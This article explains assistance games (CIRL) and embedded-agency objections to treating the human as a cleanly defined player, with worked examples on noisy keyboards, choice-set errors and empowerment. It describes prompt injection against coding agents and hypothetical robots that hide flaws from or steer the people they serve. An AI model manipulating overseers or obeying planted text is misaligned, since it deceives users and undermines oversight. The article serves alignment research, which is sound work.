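# Embedded-agency objections to the split between human and robot in assistance games

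## Assistance games and the line they draw around the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. The game has two players, a human and a robot, who share a single reward function, but only the human knows at the start what it rewards. The robot can therefore do well only by working out her goal and helping her reach it. "Robot" here means any AI system, with or without a body. Researchers use the model to study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

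People usually build an AI system by writing down an objective and letting the machine optimize it, but these objectives tend to leave things out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) describes the alternative as a machine that has no fixed, known objective and receives information about preferences while it runs.

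An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan (2026) recalls a naive plan that people discussed in the mid-2010s, which was to run IRL over a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize the resulting reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in inferring a reward function and adopting it. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning will want coffee itself. IRL also treats the person as if she were acting alone, which leaves no room for her to explain things, demonstrate them or answer questions. They therefore made the human and the robot two players in one game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an interview with the podcast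 AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes the intended behaviour as a robot that watches someone's morning routine and the next day has the coffee ready while she is still washing her face.

### The CIRL game

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple, an ordered list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P0, γ⟩

The table explains each symbol and gives its value in a small example. A human wants either tea or coffee. She has a keyboard with two keys, T and C, and the robot can make either drink. She presses a key in round one and the robot pours in round two.

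| Symbol | Meaning | Tea-and-coffee game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | the round, and which drink (if any) is on the table |
| A^H | the human action set: the moves open to the human | press T, press C |
| A^R | the moves open to the robot | pour tea, pour coffee |
| T | the dynamics: the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions | pouring tea in round two puts tea on the table |
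| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ, which says what the human wants | tea, coffee |
| R | the shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the right drink, 0 for the wrong one |
| P0 | the starting probabilities of the first state and θ | no drink yet; tea and coffee at even odds |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1 (no discounting) |

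A single draw from P0 sets the initial state and θ at the start of the game. Both players know P0, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. The dynamics then determine the next state. The definition makes θ a "static" parameter, so it stays the same throughout the game.

How does the robot learn about θ? Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, takes only past states and actions as input, so it cannot read θ off the rewards. The dynamics do not depend on θ either, so the way the world responds to an action carries no news about it. Write π^H for the human's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions in a given situation if θ has a given value. Bayes' rule then reduces to

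P(θ | history) ∝ P0(s0, θ) × π^H(first action | θ) × π^H(second action | θ) × …

where each factor π^H also takes into account what has happened so far. Beyond its starting beliefs, then, everything the robot finds out about the human's wishes comes from events that the game labels as her actions, read through an assumption about how she acts. That assumption, the human model, is not part of the tuple. A^H lists the moves she can make and leaves open which of them she will make.

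### What a key press is worth

Suppose the human presses the key for the drink she wants 90% of the time and hits the other one by mistake 10% of the time, and the robot knows this. Without a key press the robot can only guess. Whichever drink it pours, its expected reward is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now she presses T. The probability that she wants tea becomes

P(tea | T) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

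The robot pours tea and expects a reward of 0.9. If the human presses C instead, the robot pours coffee and expects the same reward. The key press therefore raises the robot's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, which is its only reason to pay attention to the keyboard. Nobody has to add a bonus for learning or obedience, because the robot shares the human's reward and can use the key press to get more of it.

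How much attention the robot gives the human depends on the other entries in the table. If the robot could also pour in round one, waiting would bring it 0.9γ and guessing immediately would bring it 0.5, so it would wait only if γ were above 5/9. The robot's starting beliefs matter more. If it starts out 95% sure that the human wants tea, then after she presses C it still puts the probability of tea at 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. It therefore pours tea whichever key she presses, so the key press is worth nothing to it and a human who wants coffee cannot get any.

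Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, find the same problem in a game where a human and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the only good move for the first shape is to place a block on the side, while the second shape allows a block on the side or on top. If the robot assumes the human builds as if she were alone, a side block at most doubles the odds it assigns to the first shape. If it initially gives that shape a probability below one third, no move of hers stops it from building the second. They solve this with a robot that interprets her moves as deliberate hints, so a single side block can be enough to tell it she wants the first shape.

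The human has reason to give such hints because she shares the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. The human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each kind is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects her to work that way would conclude that she strongly favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same calculation, making one of each gives her a higher total reward whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

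For this reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues insist on treating the human as a player, even though they prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. Alan Fern and colleagues had published an earlier model of assistance in 2014 that made the human part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a model cannot represent the human's incentive to teach. The line between the human and the rest of the world was therefore a modelling choice from the beginning.

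### The model ten years on

The definition has changed little since 2016. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the same tuple, with P0 known to both players. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the game up to house-building in a Minecraft-like world. A state is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks together with the players' positions and inventories, and θ is the finished house, which only the human can see. The players gain 1 for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect block. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than twenty possible goals. The trained assistant significantly reduced the number of actions that real participants needed to finish a house.

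According to Chan, assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. Developers instead used a cruder method, training a reward model on human preferences and optimizing against it, with no human acting alongside the AI. The Minecraft result weakens the first objection but doesn't refute it, since a grid of blocks is still very different from the settings in which people use language models.

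In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool and says that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not in itself do much to reduce existential risk. Every analytical tool simplifies, so showing that CIRL simplifies the human is not enough to show that it is flawed. An objection has to identify a conclusion that people draw from the model and that fails without the simplification.

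### Alexei and Emmy

The objections come from agent foundations, a branch of alignment research that studies what it takes for a physical system to have goals and make choices. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contains the field's best-known statement of the problem, which uses a pair of cartoon characters.

Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is smart enough to hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Nothing that happens in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, with no screen or controller separating her from it, and her decision is part of that world. She is too small to hold a full model of it in her head, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

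Alexei is separated from his world by a Cartesian split, a fixed boundary that only defined inputs and outputs can cross. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which sends actions to an environment, receives observations and rewards in return, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the split as two separate computers, one for the agent and one for the environment, that exchange messages. If an anvil falls on such an agent's head, the agent receives a signal about an anvil, whereas a person hit by one stops receiving signals altogether.

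Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she acts in, made of parts that the world can alter. Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of embeddedness:

- the agent has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- its parts are similar to the parts of its environment.

They add that these are entangled. For example, an agent much smaller than its world may have copies elsewhere in that world, making it unclear which outputs are its own.

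### Two lines, and which one is at issue

A CIRL game has two players and therefore two Cartesian splits, one between the robot and the world and one between the human and the world. Most of *Embedded Agency* concerns the first. A robot that runs on real hardware may come to reason about its own program, which leads to puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant work through one in which an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill by searching for proofs about its own behaviour, and valid logic leads it to take the five.

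The embedded-agency objections to assistance games concern the second line, the one around the human, and the two lines can fail separately. If the tea-making robot's program runs on a sealed computer in another building, connected to the kitchen by one cable, the split between robot and world is about as clean as engineering can make it, but the human is still in the kitchen, among the things the robot's actions affect. In the Minecraft study, by contrast, the participants sat outside the game, like Alexei, and could act in it only through moves that the software recognized. No block that the assistant placed could change which house was the target. The human's side of the CIRL definition held there because the software enforced it, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to assistants that work in the same world as the people they help.

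Demski and Garrabrant address the second line when they discuss delegation to a more capable machine. Such a machine has to learn the goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology", and they ask how it could reliably identify humans in the world. Wentworth (2019) made this the main subject of *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, going through the problems of embedded agency with the human in Emmy's place. Wentworth concludes that many, arguably most, of the difficulties in pointing an AI at human values are the same problems.

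Soon after CIRL appeared in 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, were looking for cases in which it breaks down. Demski and Garrabrant developed the general account of embedded agency between 2017 and 2019, and Wentworth's essay followed in December 2019. In 2020 and 2021, Alex Flint raised the embedded-agency objection against the assistance-game programme specifically.

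### Four things the game takes as given

A CIRL game stipulates a set of human actions, a complete game structure, a reward parameter θ that nothing in the game can change, and a reward defined over a state space that both players share, none of which is given for a human in the physical world.

The human action set determines which events count as the human's actions. In the tea game, she can press T or C, and the robot observes her action without having to work out who pressed the key. Some limits on the action set are simplifications. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out moves such as placing a block far from the others because they consider such moves very unlikely whatever the human's goal. Wentworth makes a more fundamental objection, that a keyboard is not the human and no other physical object carries all of her output and nothing else.

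The game structure is everything in the definition: the players, their action sets, the states, the dynamics, the possible rewards and the starting beliefs. The robot may be unsure of θ, but it knows the rest of the rules, and its learning takes place inside them. If the human wants water, the robot cannot learn this from any number of key presses, because Θ contains only tea and coffee, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, makes the same point about priors in general: a learner can recover from one that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that excludes the truth. Hadfield-Menell agrees that the choice of possible rewards deserves more work and traces many failures to missing features. In his example, Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

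By definition, actions in an assistance game change only the state, and θ is not part of the state, so neither player can change θ. Hadfield-Menell grants in the interview that a fixed θ is doubtful on some readings. If θ stands for something like a person's welfare in the philosopher's sense, it may well be fixed, though she will hardly know it in full. If it stands for how she feels from day to day, the assumption that it stays the same "is just wrong". A later model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, which Chan developed with Hadfield-Menell and others, drops the assumption that the human knows θ. For example, someone who has never had tea or coffee has to try both before her choices reliably show which she prefers. The model still assumes that she has a taste to discover, which the robot can help her find but cannot change.

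*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the stipulation a little further. It lets preferences differ from round to round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, and proves that its guarantees need this condition. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals, and an adversary picks each new preference after seeing all earlier play. In hindsight, some fixed pair of policies would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds, but the adversary can hold the actual players to an expected success rate of one half. Their expected shortfall is therefore at least a sixth of all rounds, however long they go on learning. So a guarantee for preferences that vary but are fixed in advance does not automatically extend to preferences that respond to play. The theorem does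 not show that assistance fails for a person whose tastes shift under a robot's influence, since she is not such an adversary.

Finally, the reward function takes states from S as its input, and S is also the set of states that the robot observes and plans over. Anything the human wants must therefore be expressible in terms of those states. This causes no problem in the Minecraft game, where both the goal and the world are grids of blocks. In the real world, as Wentworth observes, people care about high-level things and have no direct preferences over quantum fields, although the world consists of quantum fields. Demski and Garrabrant call it an "ontological crisis" when an agent discovers that its model, or even its goal, was framed in terms that do not match the real world. This cannot happen in a CIRL game, because the human and robot share the same S throughout.

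## What counts as an action by the human

In CIRL, the robot observes the human's action directly. A physical robot observes an event, such as a key going down, and its designers have to decide whether the human did it. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* questions that decision with a short story. An AI communicates with its operator through a screen and keyboard, and tries to work out what she wants from the typing. Sometimes a cat walks across the keys, and the AI mistakes the result for her input. The developers then install a filter to remove the cat's typing, but the filter also discards some of the operator's input that is confusing and important.

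The argument is that the robot needs some physical device to learn the human's wishes. Even if the robot never operates the device itself, other parts of the world can affect any such device, so its signals don't come only from her. A filter has to recognize the foreign signals by some feature, such as looking like gibberish, but some of her own signals will share that feature. For example, she might hammer on the keys because the kettle is on fire. The filter will therefore discard some of her output too. Better equipment, such as voice recognition, eventually has similar problems.

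Wentworth offers this as a pattern but does not prove it. No cat could trigger a key with a fingerprint reader. It is much harder to see how any device could capture all of a person's output, which also includes frowning at the tea and leaving it to go cold.

### How much harm the cat does

Suppose the cat makes 20% of the key presses and hits either key at random, while the human still hits the right key 90% of the time. If she wants tea, the probability of a T is

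0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82,

and if she wants coffee it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Starting from even odds, the probability of tea after a T is therefore 0.82 instead of 0.9.

The robot pours tea whether or not it knows about the cat, so here its ignorance does no harm. Ignorance starts to matter when the robot can act on its doubt. Suppose the robot could ask her aloud and get a certain answer, with a penalty of 0.15, so that asking would bring it 0.85. A robot that knows about the cat expects only 0.82 from pouring without asking, so it would ask. A robot that doesn't know expects 0.9, so it would pour without asking, even though asking is the better choice.

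Random noise also averages out over many presses. The key for the right drink is pressed more often, so both robots reach the right answer. A cat that favors one key causes more error. Suppose the cat now makes half of all the presses, always on T because that key is warm, while the human wants coffee. Out of 100 presses, about 55 will be T (50 by the cat and 5 by the human by mistake) and 45 will be C.

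A robot that assumes the human makes every keypress counts each T as nine-to-one evidence for tea and each C as nine-to-one evidence for coffee. After 100 presses with ten more T's than C's, its odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, to one in favour of tea. A robot that also models the cat's habit of pressing T expects many T's whatever the human wants, so it counts each T as favouring tea by only 0.95 to 0.55. Each C still favours coffee by nine to one, because only the human presses C. From the same 100 presses, this robot becomes practically certain that she wants coffee.

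Whenever the cat's share is above 4/9, further presses raise the probability the first robot assigns to the wrong drink, and nothing in the robot's calculations indicates the error.

### Whether there is a true channel to find

Assistance games usually handle an unknown by making the robot uncertain about it. Designers could give the robot several hypotheses about where the human's output lies, such as the keyboard, the microphone or the keyboard excluding the cat's keystrokes, and have it update on evidence. Wentworth anticipates this proposal and argues that uncertainty about the output channel's location cannot help if no true channel exists. The robot would settle on whichever false channel predicts best.

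This is correct for hypotheses of the form "her output channel is X", but the robot that coped with the cat didn't use one. It modeled how often each key goes down given what she wants, without separating her intended presses from her slips or the cat's presses. A woman with no cat who hits the wrong key 18% of the time would produce the same 0.82. So a robot can learn from an impure channel without first finding a pure one, provided its model of the impurities is roughly right.

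To represent the cat, however, the designers have to change the game. They have to treat the key as part of the state and her finger as one hidden cause of its movement, and they need a model of everything else that moves it. Once conditions change, they also need to distinguish her slips from the cat's steps. If the cat goes to live with a neighbour, a robot that attributed the errors to the cat will treat the keyboard as more reliable, while a robot that attributed them to her won't.

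One commenter on Wentworth's essay replies that output channels exist and anyone can create one, but that nobody can secure one against hacking or modification well enough to guarantee that its contents come from one source. A possible physical reason, also raised in the comments, is that our universe may be "physically universal", which roughly means that a suitable arrangement of matter outside a region can cause any change inside it. Reversible cellular automata, which are grid worlds whose simple rules can also run backwards, cannot have this property if they allow perfect walls. If our universe has it, no wall around a channel can last forever.

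If the reply is right, the channel only has to stay secure long enough for the task at hand, such as ordering breakfast, so security becomes a matter of degree, as it is for bank cards. But the reply addresses only whether the channel's contents come from the human, not what the channel leaves out, such as a frown that even a perfectly secure keyboard would not record.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that once the blanket's values are known, neither side carries further information about the other. Some theorists use such blankets to mark where an agent ends. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* identifies a persistent confusion in that literature between the blanket as a tool for inference and the blanket as a physical boundary. A blanket used for inference depends on which variables the modeller has included, so it can give a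 robot a workable boundary around the human but cannot show that the boundary already existed.

### Behaviour as a choice from a set

Another approach gives up on a single channel and lets the robot learn from anything a person does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that even a row of shoes by the door is evidence, because someone made the effort to line them up. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice that is approximately rational given the person's reward function. The robot needs a choice set C, which contains the options she had, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory, a course of behaviour that the reward function r can score. The probability that she chooses option c is then

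P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best. For two drinks worth 1 and 0, setting β to ln 9, about 2.2, gives the 90% accuracy of the tea-and-coffee game.

The formalism covers a wide range of behaviour:

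| What the person does | The options she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| picks one of two robot trajectories | the two trajectories | the one she picked |
| demonstrates a task | every trajectory she could have demonstrated | the one she demonstrated |
| pushes the robot's arm | every push she could have given | the planned path, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| switches the robot off | switching it off or doing nothing | the robot stopping there, as opposed to carrying on |
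| gives an instruction | every instruction that designers consider relevant | all trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal probability |
| leaves a room in some state | every state she could have left it in | all past behaviour that ends in that state |

The robot shows her the options only in the first row. In the other rows the designers have to supply the set of options, which Jeon and colleagues call "risky" because the designers may get it wrong. The set determines the sum in the denominator. Her action is evidence of her preferences only in comparison with the alternatives she had. Suppose she makes herself tea. If the robot assumes she could also have made coffee, it raises the probability that she prefers tea from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the coffee tin was empty, tea was her only option, so the fraction equals 1 whatever she prefers, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

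Jeon and colleagues also suggest learning from a person's choice between kinds of feedback. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm presumably thought that stopping it was more appropriate. To learn from this choice, the robot needs a list of the kinds of feedback available to her, which is another set the designers must supply. None of this identifies whose behaviour the robot is observing, so if a cat steps on the off switch, the robot concludes that the human wanted it to stop.

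### When the robot has the wrong list

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens when the robot is wrong about which options the human is choosing from. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she has not noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

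The human chooses from a set of options C_H, but the robot assumes the set is C_R. If she picks something outside C_R, the robot sees an event it considered impossible and can fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore examine only errors the robot cannot detect this way, where her choice lies in both sets. They sort these errors by whether the best option across both sets, judged by her true reward, was available to her (A) or not (B), and by whether C_R is too small (1), too large (2) or partly overlapping with C_H (3). B1 cannot occur, because a C_R that is too small contains only options she has.

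They tested the five remaining classes in four grid worlds of 20 × 20 squares. Each run started in the upper-left corner and lasted at most 35 steps, with a goal in the lower-right corner and lava along the way. The reward was a weighted sum of reaching the goal, touching lava and staying alive for another step. The robot knew the weight on the goal but had to infer the other two. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in C_H. The robot then inferred the weights twice, once assuming the correct set and once assuming the wrong one, and planned a route from each belief. Regret is the true reward it lost by using the wrong set. It can be negative, since a wrong assumption sometimes happens to bring the robot's belief closer to the true weights. The table gives the average over 24 cases per class.

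| Class | Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list compared with hers | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | lacks some of her options | 0.04 |
| A2 | yes | has extra options | −0.04 |
| A3 | yes | lacks some and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | no | has extra options | 0.228 |
| B3 | no | lacks some and has extra ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong belief often did not change the robot's plan. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very large regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. For comparison, the weight on reaching the goal was 2.

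The opposite values for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. Swapping the two sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case. If the human would choose the same thing from either set, the swap also exchanges the correct belief and the mistaken one, so the regret changes sign. When both orders are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. This is reassuring only as an average over randomly drawn sets, but a designer models one person and may get her set wrong in the same way every time.

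A fifth grid world shows how that can happen. People tend to take "goal" to mean "end", so the simulated human considered only routes that finish at the goal. The robot's set included one more route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. She did not consider this route, so she demonstrated a long one through some lava, and the robot inferred that she had considered the safe route and rejected it. The extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

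In the worst B3 case, the human disliked both lava and delay but could choose only between two bad routes, and she demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. Her route was the worst in the robot's set, where every other route was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible. According to Freedman and colleagues, only B3 allows this complete reversal. In the A classes, her choice is the best option in both her set and the robot's, and in B2 the robot's set also contains the options she rejected, which are worse than the one she chose.

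The same thing can happen with sugar. Suppose a woman dislikes sugar, so that each spoonful is worth −1 to her, but the only sachets within reach hold two or three spoonfuls. She takes the sachet with two. The robot initially considers it equally likely that each spoonful is worth +1 or −1 to her, and β is 1. If it knows that her options were two or three spoonfuls, it puts the probability that she dislikes sugar at 73%. If it believes that she could have taken none, one or two, it puts the probability that she likes sugar at 88%. After three such choices, the odds it gives that she likes sugar are about 400 to one.

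Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to make the robot's set too large when in doubt, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The goal example makes this rule less safe, because it also involves a set that is too large. The average benefit in A2 is also tiny compared with its spread of 0.49. The grid worlds are small and, as the paper acknowledges, randomly drawn sets are not a realistic model of people. The reversal doesn't depend on any of this, though, and the sugar example needs only three options.

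These results also count against the keyboard. The fallback for impossible choices works only if the robot can observe something outside its list. A keyboard with two keys registers everything that touches it as a T or a C, so the cat never does anything the robot considers impossible. On a full keyboard the cat could type something outside the list, but the filter in Wentworth's story discards input that doesn't look like the human's, so it would also discard the evidence that the list was wrong.

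### Helping without guessing the goal

If inferring a person's goal is so fragile, a robot might do better to leave the goal alone and give her more control over her surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, do this by rewarding the assistant for the human's empowerment. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(A₁ … A_T ; S_T | s),

where A₁ … A_T is a sequence of her actions, S_T is the state that results, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the result reveals about the sequence. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If nothing is random, E is the logarithm of the number of different end states she can bring about.

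In one test, blocks that only the assistant could move trapped a simulated human in the middle of a grid. One assistant inferred the human's goal from a list of two. It always succeeded when the true goal was on the list, and the human needed 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing, its success rate fell to 55%. It sometimes put a block on top of the goal, and the human then waited beside the block, giving no further clue. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though the human needed 4.8 steps.

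Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained to increase empowerment. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

This assistant doesn't need a list of goals, but its designers still have to define the human's actions, which are the A's in the formula. In the grid, the assistant assumed that the human could step into any free neighbouring square. In Lunar Lander, the player could choose from six combinations of thrusters. The study with real players used a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random trials. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, this measure does not separate the player's control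 from the copilot's.

Whether the robot has a reason to shut the cat out depends on which key presses count as the human's actions. Suppose the robot pours whichever drink the last key press indicates. If only the presses of her own finger count, she has one bit of empowerment when the cat is out of the room, because she can get either of two drinks. If the cat replaces 20% of her presses with random ones, the wrong drink arrives 10% of the time and her empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, so the robot has a reason to shut the cat out. If the designers instead count every key press as her action, her empowerment is one bit with or without the cat, and the robot has no reason to shut it out even if it chooses all the drinks.

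### Text that the user did not write

AI agents based on language models already have this problem with text. Such an agent receives its user's requests and the web pages it reads as one stream, with labels that mark the source of each part. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent was only supposed to read. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline that began with an instruction in the title of a public issue report. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how strongly models internally represent text as coming from the user. In four open models, text written in a user's style still registered mostly as the user's when its label marked it as the output of a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this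 measure was lowest for the planted command and 70% of the time where it was highest. The models received a label showing the true source, so the failure was in how they used it. Microsoft's *Information flow control* describes a defence in which software labels content from a public source as untrusted, and a fixed policy stops an agent that has read both untrusted and private material from posting in public. This defence does not rely on the model's judgement. However, its labels record how text arrived, which does not always identify the author, since users also paste in text that other people wrote.

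## The human as a player and as a predictable mechanism

Suppose the cat is out of the house and the robot knows that the human's own finger pressed the key. It still has to work out what the press shows about what she wants, and it can describe her in two ways. She is a physical system, which a capable robot can learn to predict. It may have noticed, for example, that after a bad night she always presses the left-hand key, T. She is also a player in a CIRL game, who chooses her moves because of what she wants. If she presses T after a bad night, a robot that treats her as a player concludes that she wants tea, while one that treats her as a mechanism learns nothing about tea, since she would have pressed T anyway.

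The CIRL tuple doesn't include a model of the human's behavior, so she can be described either as a player or as a predictable mechanism. When researchers solve the game, they add the assumption that she plays well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) look for the optimal policy pair, the two policies that together earn the highest expected reward. This is the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before she observes θ. The paper adds that a robot in the real world would also have to deal with coordination problems and with uncertainty about its partner's strategy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the robot's policy in the pair is optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action, which real people don't do.

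In 2016, MIRI researchers looking for failures of CIRL concentrated on this assumption. They gave a hypothetical robot a correct model of the world and a prior that included the best reward function, so that neither could cause a failure. The robot interprets the human's actions as optimal play, even where its own world model predicts that she will play differently. If she makes only occasional random errors, its estimate still moves towards the right θ. Systematic errors are more dangerous, and the researchers gave three examples.

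### Circular preferences

A woman choosing between two options at a time picks A over B, B over C and C over A. People sometimes make cyclic choices like this, for instance when they weigh risks. Offered all three at once, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot decides which options to show her, and showing all three reduces the payoff by 1. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: B is worth 10 to her and C is worth 5, or B is worth 5 and C is worth 10. A is worth nothing in both cases.

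A robot that expects optimal play assumes she will take the best option it offers. It therefore expects 10 from offering B and C under either hypothesis, 9 from offering all three, and an average of 7.5 from offering a pair that includes A. So it offers B and C. She always picks B from that pair, and the robot becomes certain that B is worth 10. If it had offered all three, she would have picked C half the time, and the robot would then have become certain that C is worth 10.

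The robot's world model predicted B before she chose, so her choice should not have changed the robot's beliefs. For any agent that updates by Bayes' rule, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its present belief. This robot violates that condition because it assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 0.5 while knowing that it will soon assign it a probability of 1.

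### The puzzle and the hint

In the next example, the human wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but needs a hint, which the robot could give her. A CIRL policy can be any function from θ and the history of the game to her actions, no matter how much thinking it would require. If typing the solution is one of her possible actions, then under the optimal policy she types it whenever she wants the puzzle solved.

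Suppose a solution to the puzzle is worth 1 if the human wants one and 0 if she doesn't, both are equally likely, and giving a hint subtracts 0.1. A robot that expects her to play optimally thinks she will solve the puzzle unaided if she wants a solution. It therefore values silence at 0.5 and a hint at 0.4, and stays silent. She gives up, and the robot concludes that she never wanted a solution. A robot that knew her limits would value silence at 0, because she would give up even if she wanted a solution, so it would give her the hint, which is still worth 0.4.

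### The house with hidden flaws

In the last example, the robot builds a house, and the human then approves it or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80% of the time and she can see any flaws. It can also build manipulatively, hiding every flaw. An openly built house is worth 10 if she approves it, and any house she tears down is worth 0. The robot is unsure how she feels about manipulation. Under θ0 she objects to it, and a manipulative house that she approves is worth −100. Under θ1 she thinks manipulation is wonderful, and the same house is worth 11.

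The MIRI researchers took the manipulative house to be the cooperative solution, with the human rejecting it if it is flawed. They did not fix the robot's starting odds, however, and the odds matter. Building openly is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A robot that expects optimal play assumes that she will tear a manipulative house down under θ0 and approve it under θ1. At even odds, one such house is worth

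0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5.

So for a single house the robot builds openly, unless it starts out giving θ1 a probability above 8/11, or about 73%.

The manipulative house can still pay as an experiment. Suppose the robot will build n houses, without discounting, and expects her response to the first to reveal θ. If she approves, it will go on hiding flaws and earn 11 each time. If she tears the house down, it will build openly from then on. Starting with a manipulative house is then worth

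0.5 × 11n + 0.5 × 8(n − 1) = 9.5n − 4,

compared with 8n for building openly throughout. For two houses this gives 15 against 16, and for three it gives 24.5 against 24. At even odds, then, the example needs at least three houses.

A real human cannot see the hidden flaws, so she approves the first house even if she hates manipulation. The robot takes her approval as proof of θ1 and hides the flaws in the other two houses. It believes it has earned 33, but if θ0 is true, it has earned −300.

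The example doesn't strictly fit the definition of CIRL, in which both players see the whole state. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* therefore suggests that the model may not be flexible enough to represent manipulation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which each player can have private information and can affect what the other observes, so a robot can hide a flaw. Assuming optimal play would still lead to errors in these games. In an optimal pair, each policy is the best response to the other, so a human who objected to manipulation would expect the builder to hide flaws and would have its houses torn down. If a real homeowner trusts the builder and approves, the robot makes the same mistake as before.

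### One model of the human or two

Armstrong (2016) argues in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an agent will force people to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximize if it models them as rational and can also predict and steer them. If someone threatens a person with a gun and tells her to report that she is perfectly happy, an agent that assumes people are always rational would infer that she enjoys being threatened, rather than that she is lying.

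In the comments, Jessica Taylor tried to write down the kind of agent Armstrong had in mind. It has a predictive model P, which gives the probability of each human response h to a robot action a. It also has a separate model Q, which it uses to infer θ from her response. When the reward depends only on the two actions and θ, the agent gives action a the score

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_θ Q(θ | h, a) × R(a, h; θ).

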